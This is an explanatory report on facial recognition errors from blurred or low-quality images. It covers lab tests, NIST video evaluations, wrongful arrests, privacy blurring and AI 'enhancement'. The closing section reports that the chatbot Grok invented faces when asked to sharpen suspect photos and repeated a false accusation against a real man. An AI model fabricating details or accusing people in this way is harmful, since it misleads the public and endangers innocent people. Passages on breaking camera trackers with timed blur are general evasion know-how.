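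In each of 256 runs, they drew a gallery of 167 faces and searched it with 167 probes, 83 of people in the gallery and 84 of people who were not. They used ArcFace at the threshold its developers recommend, and applied the degradations one at a time, at several strengths.

| Degradation | What changed in the probe |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Every pixel value multiplied by between 0.25 and 4 |
| Brightness | Up to 100 added to or taken from every pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255 |
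| Motion blur | A horizontal smear of 20 to 100 pixels |
| Pose | The head turned by up to five steps either way |
| Resolution | The picture shrunk to between 64 and 1 per cent of its size, then enlarged again |

The experiment is reported in a 2025 preprint and in the final paper, *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2026). In both versions, false negatives rose as image quality fell. The preprint identified blur and low resolution as the main causes. In the final paper, resolution had by far the largest effect, and blur, brightness and contrast had smaller but sizeable effects. Head rotation mattered less.

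False positives were most common when the probe was close to its original quality, and generally fell as the damage increased. The preprint also reports that low contrast or high brightness could produce many false positives. The final paper omits this and reports that the false positive rate was particularly sensitive to heavy blur and low brightness. Both versions plot the error rates as curves without a table of values, so they are better for comparing conditions than for finding exact rates.

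### A reversed conclusion about false matches

In the preprint, the highest false positive rate was a twentieth of the highest false negative rate. The final paper instead reports a false positive rate substantially higher than the false negative rate. Cuellar and colleagues attribute this to a permissive threshold, but both versions describe using the developers' recommended threshold, so it probably doesn't explain the reversal.

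A change in how false matches were counted is a more likely cause. The preprint appears to count each comparison between two faces, whereas the final paper counts each search. If 1 per cent of comparisons give a false match, a search of 167 faces returns at least one wrong person 81 per cent of the time. The gallery also changed, from one that resembled the US population to one with equal numbers by race and gender, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

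The preprint also argued that face recognition was more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. It compared a false positive rate of 0.0001 per cent for face recognition with 0.1 per cent for fingerprints and 1.01 per cent for firearms. However, NIST sets the threshold in its one-to-one tests to give a false positive rate of one in a million, or 0.0001 per cent, so the face recognition figure was almost certainly chosen in advance rather than measured. At that rate, a search of ten million faces would produce about ten false matches. The final paper drops the comparison and urges caution about comparing error rates across forensic disciplines.

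### Who the errors fall on

The preprint found consistently higher error rates for women and Black people, with the highest for Black women. The final paper's results are more mixed. False positive rates were often higher for Black people, particularly Black women, and often lowest for white men. These gaps narrowed as image quality fell.

For false negatives, the gaps between groups widened instead, and the worst-affected group depended on the type of degradation. White women had especially high false negative rates under blur and altered contrast, while Black men had especially high rates under low brightness. Low resolution harmed recognition for everyone, but more for Black and Asian people.

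These comparisons drew on a pool of 32,425 white faces and only 2,298 Black ones, so the balanced samples reused the Black faces far more often. The generator was trained on pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and may produce less varied faces for groups that are rarer there, which would make those faces easier to confuse. Cuellar and colleagues note, though, that earlier tests on real faces also found more false positives for Black people.

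The experimenters used a common setting that pulls each generated face towards the average one. This makes the pictures look better but the people more alike, and that similarity may have raised the false positive rate for everyone.

The experiment probably makes false negatives look rarer than they are in police work. StyleGAN3 makes only one picture of each invented person, so the probe seems to have been a damaged copy of the gallery photo, and without the damage it would have matched perfectly. A real probe is a different photograph, perhaps taken years later, from above, of someone wearing a hood. The experimenters also made the software continue when it found no face, which a working system might refuse to do. That would tend to have the opposite effect.

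### Whether blur protects innocent people

Cuellar and colleagues describe degradation as a kind of natural filter against false positives. In the example above, blurring moved the probe away from both Anna and Beth. Degradation may similarly move a probe away from every sharp face in the gallery until none falls within the threshold. In that case, a poor image would make an innocent person less likely to be falsely matched.

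Other experiments have found the reverse. The final paper cites two studies led by Pangelinan. In the 2024 study, blur and low resolution could raise the false positive rate. In the 2026 study, degrading both the probe and the gallery pictures raised it substantially. Two poor pictures may resemble each other because both have lost the details that distinguish one face from another.

A filter that works on 167 faces can also fail on a large gallery. Suppose blur cuts the false match rate from one in a hundred to one in 100,000. A search of 167 faces would then return a wrong person about 0.2 per cent of the time, but a search of ten million would return about 100 wrong people.

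When police review a ranked list with no threshold, nothing filters out low-scoring candidates. Suppose they run 1,000 searches for different people, 500 of whom are in the gallery. If the pictures are poor and the software ranks the right person first in 80 per cent of those 500 searches, the top candidate is right 400 times and wrong 600 times. With perfect pictures and perfect software, the top candidate would still be wrong 500 times, because better pictures cannot help find people who are not in the gallery.

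The result then depends on the reviewer, who has to reject the false candidates using the same poor picture. The final paper cites research suggesting that newer algorithms may make this harder, because the wrong people they return look more like the right person.

### An earlier test with look-alikes

In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023), Norman, Agarwal and Farid tested ArcFace and an older network, FaceNet, on a task modelled on a police line-up. They gave each network a probe photo and six gallery photos. One gallery photo was a different picture of the same person, and the others showed the five most similar people in the collection. They used one collection of 10,575 real people and another of 8,000 artificial people rendered by commercial software.

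Both networks had scored 95 to 99 per cent in earlier tests. On the real faces here, FaceNet chose correctly 73.1 per cent of the time and ArcFace 82.7 per cent. Random choice among six photos would give 16.7 per cent, but the task is harder than a choice among six random photos because the five wrong ones are the closest matches in a collection of thousands. A photo that matches better than those five would also match better than nearly all the rest, so the task is close to a search of the whole collection.

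The choice of decoys mattered as much as most kinds of image degradation. FaceNet's accuracy on the artificial faces rose from 75.5 to 94.9 per cent when the five decoys were less similar. Norman and colleagues also varied the probe image, again with artificial faces.

| Probe | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.5% | 95.6% |
| Dark glasses or a mask | 68.2% | 91.4% |
| Head turned more than 30 degrees | 70.5% | 93.8% |
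| Low light | 75.1% | 95.9% |
| All three | 63.1% | 88.4% |

Low light alone made almost no difference. Accuracy also fell as Norman and colleagues reduced the resolution or added blur, noise or heavy compression, but by different amounts on real and artificial faces. On undamaged probes, ArcFace's error rate was 4.4 per cent for artificial faces and 17.3 per cent for real ones. The Pennsylvania experiment also tested ArcFace on artificial faces, although from a different kind of generator, so its results may also understate error rates on real faces.

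ArcFace's accuracy varied little by race or gender in this test, ranging from 95.1 to 96.6 per cent across groups. FaceNet scored 81.0 per cent for white faces and 76.0 per cent for Black faces, but only 208 of the faces were Black. The line-up always included the right person, so the test could not measure false positives when that person is absent.

ArcFace dates from 2019 and FaceNet from 2015, so even the October 2026 paper describes how an old algorithm fails.

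### NIST's tests on poor video

Commercial face recognition software has improved a great deal on poor video. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares 31 algorithms that 11 companies submitted in 2024 with the best algorithms from 2015 on the same footage. The footage shows people walking past cameras, often without looking at them. The miss rate is the proportion of people in the gallery whom the software failed to identify.

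| Setting | Faces in the gallery | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 in 18 minutes of video | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 in 48 minutes | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 in 133 hours | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 10 in 48 hours | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 in 10 hours | 26% | 1% |
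| Television and press video | 935 | 100 in about 12 hours | 62% | 20% |

The false positives matter as much as the miss rates. The arena software missed only 3 per cent of the people it was looking for, but its setting allowed a false alarm about every 40 minutes with just 480 people on the list. The press video remained difficult because the celebrities' heads are turned well away from the camera and the gallery pictures were also uncontrolled.

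These galleries are also much smaller than a police database. In an earlier round, NIST limited galleries to 48,000 because the lower quality of faces in video undermines accuracy, according to Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows*. The galleries behind the 2024 results in the table are no larger than that.

Hom and colleagues also tested cameras with long lenses at 300, 650 and 1,000 metres. Over such distances, turbulence from the mixing of warm and cool air bends the light and makes the picture shimmer and smear. Recognition was still possible at 300 metres even in strong turbulence, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. The subjects cooperated, and the algorithms were set to give a false alarm in 1 per cent of searches for people not in the database.

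Video has an advantage over a single photograph because the software can choose the best moments. Hom and colleagues give an invented example in which the software finds the same woman three times in one clip and searches for her each time. In one search she scores 4.498, above the threshold of 4.0, which counts as a success for the whole clip. In the other two she scores 1.626 and 2.798, and a different woman tops the list with 3.142 and 2.901. The threshold would discard both wrong matches, but a reviewer working from a ranked list might see them.

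An attacker who wants to avoid recognition therefore has to spoil every good view, just as an attacker must with cars that remember a sign after detecting it once. The NIST test doesn't measure how hard that is, because evasion is outside its scope and nobody in the footage tried to interfere with the cameras.

### Rejecting bad pictures

One remedy is to measure the quality of each probe image and refuse to search with the worst. NIST slides from 2025 illustrate this with eight probes, three of which fail to match the right person. Discarding the three with the lowest quality scores leaves five, one of which fails, so the miss rate drops from 37.5 to 20 per cent. But one of the discarded probes would have matched correctly.

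ROC, a face recognition company, argued in a talk at a NIST conference that some poor samples may never be solved if all the best algorithms fail on them, and that often a system can do no better than flag and reject them. Rejecting them would protect innocent people from searches that are unlikely to succeed. It would also help an attacker who only wants to avoid being identified, so a system would need to treat a run of rejected pictures from one camera as a fault to investigate.

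### Hiding in one frame and losing a trail

Surveillance systems also follow people without identifying them by name. A tracker gives each detected person a number and tries to keep it on the same person from frame to frame. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that researchers should judge attacks by what happens to that number over time. Most of the attacks they review use printed patterns or clothing, which leave the camera's picture clear, but the argument applies equally to degradation.

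An attack that spoils few frames can disrupt tracking more than one that spoils many. Suppose a camera films a person for ten minutes. If blur makes the detector miss them in 60 per cent of frames, scattered evenly, the tracker can bridge the gaps. If the blur instead lasts for four continuous seconds, it spoils less than 1 per cent of the frames, but most trackers drop a missing person sooner than that. When the person reappears, the tracker assigns them a new number, and the record shows two people who each stayed for part of the time.

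An attacker has to succeed in nearly every frame to suppress an alert that any single detection would trigger. One well-timed gap may be enough to break a trail, although the system could rejoin the two parts if it later gets a clear view of the face.

If two people cross while the picture is poor, the tracker may also attach the first person's number to the second, much as the drones in the sound experiments began to follow the wrong person. For an operator this may be worse than a lost trail, because the record looks continuous and could place a bystander at a scene they never visited. Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend that tests report such identity errors and that systems flag suspicious switches and breaks, but they describe the existing defences as fragmented.

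### What infrared cameras add

Many surveillance sites use thermal cameras at night, alone or with ordinary ones. Thermal cameras record the heat bodies give off, so they work in the dark, and a lamp that dazzles an ordinary camera may leave their picture clear. In a system that uses both, blinding the ordinary camera might not hide a person. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that results from ordinary cameras alone can overstate or understate the practical risk.

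Researchers have made patches and clothing that mislead both visible-light and thermal cameras, including heated clothing that the wearer can switch on when needed. Degrading the images from both cameras is a different problem, because glare and flicker in visible light have little effect on a thermal sensor. Shaking or covering a housing that holds both cameras could still affect both.

The benefit also depends on how the software combines the ordinary and thermal pictures. If it looks for people in the ordinary picture first and then checks the thermal one, it could fail like the cars that discarded good radar readings because their software had detected no object in the blurred camera image. Thermal pictures also show little of the detail needed to search ordinary photographs for a match, so an attacker who blinds only the ordinary camera may still be detected as a person but be impossible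 to identify.

Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest using disagreement between the two cameras as a warning. If a warm figure walks through a scene that looks empty in the ordinary camera's image, someone may have interfered with that camera, though on a dark or foggy night the image may just be too poor to show the figure.

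## Case reports from surveillance and the privacy question

A detective who runs a still from a shop's camera through face recognition does not know the right answer in advance, whereas a tester does. A wrong match usually becomes known only when the person identified can show that they were somewhere else. Most of the public record therefore comes from lawsuits and the lawyers who bring them.

### A phone photograph of a screen

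Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, spent a night in jail in August 2024 over a crime in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. The fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights group. It contains Dillon's allegations against the police, not a court's findings.

In November 2023, cameras at a McDonald's filmed a man who repeatedly asked a young girl to leave with him. An officer used a phone to photograph the footage on a computer screen. Dillon's lawyers believe the police searched with these photographs, not with a copy of the video. If so, the images they used had glare and colour distortion from the phone, on top of the footage's already poor quality. The man's face was also turned away and partly in shadow.

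A sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". That figure is a similarity score, not a 93 per cent chance that the pictures show the same person. If ten people in the database scored 93, at most one of them could be the man in the restaurant. The lawyers allege that the sergeant did not pass on how many candidates the search returned or how the others scored.

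Florida's face database held over 38.5 million images in 2022, so at a false match rate of one in a million, even a sharp probe image could match dozens of strangers.

A better picture might still have kept Dillon off the list, but the police also had other evidence against the match. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. Dillon had told the investigator by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Number-plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around that date, though this is weak evidence, since he could have travelled another way. According to the complaint, the investigator left all of this out of the warrant application, along with the poor quality of the images. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

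### Why the witness agreed with the software

The warrant application cited a witness, the manager, who had picked Dillon out of six photographs and written that she was completely sure. Dillon's lawyers argue that her choice merely repeated the software's error, because the software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage, while the police had chosen the other five for their resemblance to Dillon.

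Some made-up numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from six photographs 90 per cent of the time. If the police found an innocent suspect without relying on appearance, the witness has no reason to prefer that photograph and picks it about one time in six. If software chose the innocent suspect as a look-alike, the witness might pick it 80 per cent of the time. If the other evidence makes the suspect equally likely to be guilty or innocent, the witness's choice raises the probability of guilt from 50 to 84 per cent in the first case, but only to 53 per cent in the second.

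The witness in an earlier Detroit case had not even been in the shop on the day of the theft. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes how police searched with a blurry still of the watch thief and got back an expired driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. They then showed a line-up to the witness, a security contractor who knew the thief only from the same poor footage. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about thirty hours.

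### Poor pictures and poor police work

Accounts of at least four wrongful arrests in the US describe a poor-quality probe image. Two are the arrests of Dillon and Robert Williams. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law* describes a third, in which a St Louis detective identified Christopher Gatlin from a grainy still of a hooded attacker. In the fourth, Futurism reports, a search based on grainy CCTV video returned a photograph of Trevis Williams in New York. He told Cranmore (2025), in *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny*, that the wanted man was eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than he was. A face search ignores height and weight, so the officers had to make that comparison themselves.

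In other cases the picture may have been good enough. British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, in January 2026 for a burglary in Milton Keynes. Wilding (2026) reports in *The rise of facial recognition policing* that the interviewing officers laughed when Choudhury asked whether the man in the image looked anything like him. If they could see the difference, the officers who had compared the pictures before the arrest could have seen it too. Choudhury's lawyer, Gould (2026), adds in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the database photograph was more than four years old. Choudhury had no convictions, and his picture was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

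Information about the picture can also be lost before it reaches the arresting officers. Yu and Wessler's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator emailed a still to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and sent back her name. The investigator told the first police force that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how, and told the next two forces only that somebody had "recognized" her. Detectives in those two forces did not know that software was involved, so they could not ask how good the picture was.

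The role of poor image quality is harder to establish than these cases suggest. In tests by Cuellar and colleagues, degradation mostly caused missed matches, while a ranked list contains many people other than the one sought, however good the probe image is. Wilding reports that South Wales Police paid damages in November 2025 to a man whom officers had arrested although he ranked 32nd in such a list.

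### How many cases there are

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler counted 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States. Dillon's lawyers put the number at 15 in July, after the case of Jalil Richardson, whom Jacksonville authorities held for nearly three months. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) attributes a count of more than two dozen since 2019 to Dillon's lawyers. The difference may come from what each count includes.

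All of these figures are probably too low, and the most recent years are the least complete. Gatlin's arrest took more than three years to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took almost five. The known victims also tend to be people with a strong alibi, such as living in another state. Someone who lived near the crime, had no alibi and pleaded guilty would not appear on any list.

The rate of misidentification is even harder to work out. British police run more than 25,000 searches a month on the national database of custody photographs, but nobody publishes how many lead to the arrest of the wrong person. A lawyer for London's Metropolitan Police told the High Court in January 2026 that misidentification by live cameras was "a vanishingly small problem". Wilding points out that people the police question or arrest may never learn that software had picked them out, so the complaints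 that reach lawyers can't confirm or refute that claim.

A systematic audit can find wrongful arrests that never led to a lawsuit. Under its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit agreed to review every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which police used a face search to make an arrest or get a warrant, and to tell prosecutors where no independent evidence supported the arrest or warrant. The review would still miss a wrongful arrest if the other evidence was also mistaken.

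### Blurry pictures in a shop's database

The poor-quality image in these arrests was usually the probe, but in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, alleged that many of the poor-quality images were in the gallery (FTC, 2023). Rite Aid settled without a trial.

Rite Aid's cameras compared shoppers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of people staff suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. Employees built the database from security footage, phone photographs and sometimes pictures of video monitors. Under company rules, images were supposed to be evenly lit and show the face turned to the camera, but an employee told the supplier that most images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate. The cameras did not adjust to changes in daylight, and many of the incidents happened at night, when the pictures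 were worst.

A blurred probe image affects one search, but the software compares a blurred gallery image with everyone who enters a shop. One person's gallery entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. Staff in the Bronx added another image in May 2020, and by July it had caused over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5 per cent of the company's total in that period. More than 99 per cent of them came from the Los Angeles area. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of that entry's alerts, and marked all of those as bad matches.

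The FTC does not describe these pictures, so something other than blur may have made them match so many people. Blur is still a plausible cause, since some controlled tests found more false matches when both pictures were of poor quality.

The complaint devotes as much space to the staff as to the pictures. Rite Aid seldom checked whether employees had received their one or two hours of training. Alerts generally left out the software's confidence score. Rite Aid told employees to call out the suspect's name before asking a person to leave, but most entries had no name. Staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts, so the company could not track how often the software was wrong. The company did know that a single poor picture could set off many false alerts, and an executive once told the supplier about an entry that had caused dozens on the day it was added. Employees stopped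 and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case, they called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture that staff described as showing a white woman with blonde hair.

Rite Aid replied that the system was a pilot in a limited number of shops and that it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. The FTC reports thousands of false alerts but no error rate, and none can be calculated because of Rite Aid's missing records.

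A 2025 review found that a sizeable portion of Scottish police custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 were too poor for face matching. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* links this to the low success rate of searches. With a strict enough threshold, poor gallery photographs make the software miss people rather than raise false alarms.

### Blocking cameras on purpose

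People have also deliberately degraded surveillance images. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, demonstrators who feared identification pointed lasers at cameras and blocked the cameras' view with umbrellas. In London, opponents of a daily charge on older, more polluting vehicles damaged or covered many of the number-plate cameras that enforce it, especially when the charging zone expanded in 2023. Both groups had political motives, but drivers also obscure their own plates to avoid tolls and speeding fines.

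These methods are much cruder than those in the laboratory experiments. Most of the people involved wanted the camera to record nothing useful and did not care how the software processed the image. No publicly documented surveillance case seems to involve a blur or stripe pattern designed to attack a particular model.

Existing laws on criminal damage cover attacks on the cameras themselves, so recent legislation has concentrated on plates and faces. Since October 2025, coating or covering a plate so that a camera can't record it has been a crime in Florida rather than a traffic infraction. It is also a crime there to buy or sell devices made for this purpose, and a felony to use one to commit another crime. An unreadable plate mainly costs the toll operator money, but a misread plate can lead to a stranger being billed.

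In Britain, the Crime and Policing Bill, as the government introduced it in 2025, would make it an offence to conceal one's identity at a protest in an area that police have designated. A scarf serves the same purpose as a smeared lens, although it doesn't degrade the image. Wilding reports pulling a T-shirt over the face when passing a police face recognition van, but deciding on a later visit that this was pointless, partly because the software can now identify masked faces. The bill would also open up the possibility of face searches on the driving-licence database, which would enlarge the pool of people a search could name.

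### Blurring faces to protect people

Photographers, mapping services and publishers of research images often blur faces and number plates before release. Some blur is reversible in principle. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, tested how far this holds for the software people actually use.

They compared Gaussian blur with pixelation, which here divides the hidden area into blocks and gives each block one average colour. To reverse the blur, their program looked for a picture that would produce the published image if somebody blurred it in the same way:

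x* = the picture x that makes ‖y − G(x)‖ smallest

where y is the published image, G is the blurring software, and the double bars measure the difference between two images. The program started from random noise and adjusted the picture thousands of times.

This works for Gaussian blur because few pictures lead to the same blurred result. It fails for pixelation because pixelating an already pixelated image changes nothing, so even the pixelated image is as good a solution as the true picture.

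Mahloujifar and colleagues then had software read the restored images. In a separate test, they trained software on hidden digits with the correct answers attached, without restoring the images. The table gives the percentage of characters each method read correctly. A 4 × 4 pixelation leaves 16 blocks in the hidden area.

| How the image was hidden | Number plates, before reversal | Number plates, after reversal | House-number digits, software trained on hidden examples |
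|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter Gaussian blur | 35% | 88% | 84% |
| Heavier Gaussian blur | 26% | 60% | 72% |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 | 24.6% | 24.6% | 55.1% |
| Pixelation, 2 × 2 | 23% | 23% | 23.8% |
| One colour for the whole area | 22% | 22% | 19.6% |

The plate reader scored 22 per cent by guessing, as shown by its score when the plate was a single colour. Against this baseline, the lighter blur hid most of the plate from ordinary software, but someone willing to reverse the blur could recover almost all of it. The last column shows that the trained software read more than half of the digits in the 4 × 4 pixelated images, even though nobody could restore those images, because it only had to choose among ten possibilities for each digit.

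For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether they could identify people from blurred faces. The number of candidates probably matters too. Picking one face from millions using 16 coloured blocks should be hard, but an investigator or a stalker with a short list of names could pixelate a photograph of each person and see which matched best.

The reversal also depended on the attacker knowing the exact blurring software, its settings and the area it covered. This is realistic for a research collection published with its code, but less so for a news photograph that a website has compressed. Police could not sharpen a smeared CCTV still in this way, and software that seems to do so may be generating a made-up face.

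Obscuring the faces made the images only slightly less useful, at least for training other software. A classifier trained on ImageNet with unaltered faces was right 75.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75.0 when trained with blurred faces, 75.4 with one-colour pixelation and 75.1 with black boxes. These figures don't support the researchers' description of blur as the most useful method. Blur had an advantage mainly in software that maps the position of people's bodies, where one measure fell from 63.5 to 61.7 with blur, 61.2 with pixelation and 61.0 with black boxes. For most purposes, there seems to be little reason to prefer blur except that it looks nicer. None of these tests measures the loss to a reader, a historian or a court that needs to see the face.

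### Who a poor picture protects

Suppose a newspaper pixelates a protester's face and police search with the published picture anyway. If the system returns only strong matches, it will probably return nobody, and the pixelation will have protected the protester without harming anyone. If it returns the fifty nearest faces, the protester may still be safe, but fifty strangers become possible suspects. The same applies to a burglar who dazzles a shop's camera. Much therefore depends on whether police may search with a degraded picture and what they may do with the results.

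Detroit has some of the strictest rules. The police directive in the ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) requires examiners to describe the quality of each probe and to reject the request if the picture is unsuitable. If a search produces a lead, they must list anything about the probe that might make the result less reliable, such as low light or the angle of the face. They must also disclose how many other photographs of the same person were in the database. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) describes these as pictures that "did not show up as a potential lead", and they can be evidence of a mistake. If the software matched one old photograph of a man but not four others, the match may be due more to that photograph than to his face.

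Detroit police may no longer hold a line-up based only on a face search, or make an arrest based only on a face search and a line-up.

Other rules are looser:

| Authority | What happens to a poor probe |
|---|---|
| New York police | The examiner tells the investigator, who may send other images. Staff may crop, rotate or brighten a picture but not materially alter it. |
| Fargo, North Dakota | The 2026 policy has no rule on image quality. Officers should submit all the images from an incident. |
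| Jacksonville Beach, Florida | According to Dillon's lawyers, the policy has no procedure for judging quality. |
| Police in England and Wales | National guidance includes "consideration of image quality". |

The New York rules come from the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026). The rules in the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) followed the arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman. Fargo's police chief admitted to MPR News (2026) that the department had made errors in her case. The British wording comes from the Home Office's *Police* (2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question about searches with composite pictures of suspects. Staffordshire Police told Wilding that it had used such composites, which evolved from the police sketch. An academic who helped develop the system said that recognition rates with composites were very poor.

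None of these rules sets a numerical threshold, such as a minimum number of pixels between the eyes. A fixed minimum would be easy to check afterwards, but it would reject some small but clear pictures and accept large ones with the face in shadow. Leaving the decision to examiners avoids this, but it relies on people who want to solve the case to turn down the only picture they have.

Police forces argue that the checks made after a search are the safeguard. The New York department states that it has never arrested anyone solely on a face recognition result. That may be true even of Trevis Williams's arrest, if officers counted a witness's choice from a line-up as further evidence. *Police use of facial recognition*, a British government factsheet, describes a trained operator who checks each possible match before an investigator weighs the other evidence. In Choudhury's case, officers compared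 the pictures and still arrested him.

A senior British officer told the High Court that each arrest by traditional methods costs 53.9 per cent more in officers' time than one made with facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police confirmed to Wilding that the figure leaves out the cost of the technology and the seriousness of the offences. British forces have also lobbied to keep a lower match threshold because it gave them more leads, although they knew that it produced more false matches for women and people of colour. A rule on image quality would help little if the threshold were low enough to let weak matches through.

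Regulators have mostly asked for better procedures. All five of Britain's non-interim biometrics commissioners have called for stronger regulation. In 2026, the country's data protection regulator audited five police forces and found that they complied better when using live cameras than when searching stored images, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. A search of stored images led to Choudhury's arrest.

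Rights groups doubt that procedures are enough. INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, argues in *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* that once the software suggests a face, officers look for confirmation rather than reasons to reject it. The network wants courts to exclude evidence from searches that the police did not disclose. Yu and Wessler report that more than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of the technology. A ban would have spared Dillon, but it would also prevent searches that find the right person, and nobody has published a count of those to compare with the wrongful arrests.

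Better gallery pictures would reduce one source of error, but they would also reduce privacy. British police can also request searches of passport photographs, which meet an international standard, as the Home Office (2026) explains in its rules for handling requests. Those pictures should be much better than hurried custody photographs, but they show millions of people whom the police have never arrested, any of whom could be returned as the nearest match to a poor-quality still.

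## Case reports and tests on misinformation

Degraded images can mislead newspaper readers and voters as well as detectives, in four ways. People can ask AI to sharpen real but blurry footage, and the software adds details that the camera never recorded. Forgers can make fake footage grainy to hide its flaws. Blur and compression can make the software that fact-checkers use to recognise AI-made pictures less accurate. Finally, somebody could interfere with a camera so that it records something false, or dismiss a true recording by claiming such interference. Fact-checkers have documented many cases of sharpened footage and grainy fakes, and researchers have tested in the laboratory how blur and compression affect detection software, but the fourth way is still conjecture.

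### Sharpened pictures of a suspect

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. The next day the FBI released grainy security-camera pictures of a "person of interest". FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* reports that some people found the pictures too blurry and tried to clean them up with AI. Several used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

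Besides sharpening the image, Grok replaced the US flag on the man's shirt with a white patch of random shapes, distorted his sunglasses and drew a different person's face, according to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*. Another request made him look like Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. CBS News found a version in which he looked much older than 22, the age of the man police later arrested.

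The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one of these pictures on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect". The man in it wore a watch that does not appear in any of the FBI's photos. People shared the post more than 1,000 times. The office later added a note that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced but refused to remove the post because it does not delete posts. *Computer, Enhance*, a newsletter article on such cases, reports that the sheriff himself posted the picture to try to help and that it had a visible Grok watermark.

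A former police chief, Jim Bueermann, told FOX 13 that such pictures hamper an investigation. Someone who recognises the man in the FBI's photo may not call the police if the more widely shared picture looks nothing like him.

The altered pictures also misled people after the arrest. When the authorities released a mugshot of the suspect, Tyler Robinson, TikTok and X users compared it with a Grok version and argued from the chin, mouth and nose that the police had the wrong man, but the faces differed because Grok had made up the one in its version.

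The sharpened pictures do not seem to have led anyone to accuse a particular innocent person. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that posts did accuse Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old from Toronto, but Futurism traces that accusation to an account that posed as a Reno television station and used his real name and photo. Grok then repeated the accusation in replies to users. CBS News counted ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect. *Computer, Enhance* mistakenly describes these as ten invented faces.

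### A made-up face and two real men

On 7 January 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the bystander video, so X users uploaded frames and asked Grok to remove it. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, could not establish who first posted the results. One Facebook post asked readers to identify the man and call the Minneapolis police. He was smiling in some of the images and held his phone differently in others, which is a sign that the software made up new details each time.

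By the next morning people had attached the name Steve Grove to the face. MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes the anger directed at two men with that name. Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, told Tuquero he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other Steve Grove is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which said it suspected a "coordinated online disinformation campaign".

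Tuquero notes that the gun-shop owner resembles the man in the AI pictures. Someone may have searched for a match, since the millions of photos online nearly always include somebody who looks like an invented face. But nobody knows where the name came from, so it may have come before the pictures.

PolitiFact rated the pictures false on 8 January, and the Star Tribune and other outlets named the agent as Jonathan Ross. Court documents showed that a car had dragged Ross in an earlier traffic stop, which matched details the US vice president had given publicly. Federal officials declined to confirm the name.

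Hany Farid, who also worked on Norman and colleagues' line-up test of face recognition, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details". Many different faces can produce the same averaged pixels, so the original face cannot be identified from them, and a mask leaves even less information than blur.

### A phone that became a gun

On 24 January 2026, immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, also in Minneapolis. Someone used AI to turn one very blurry frame of a bystander's video into a crisp picture. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, laid the AI picture over the original frame. In the AI version, a kneeling agent has no head or hands, a boot looks like a chunk of ice, and another agent's hand has a clearly drawn wedding ring.

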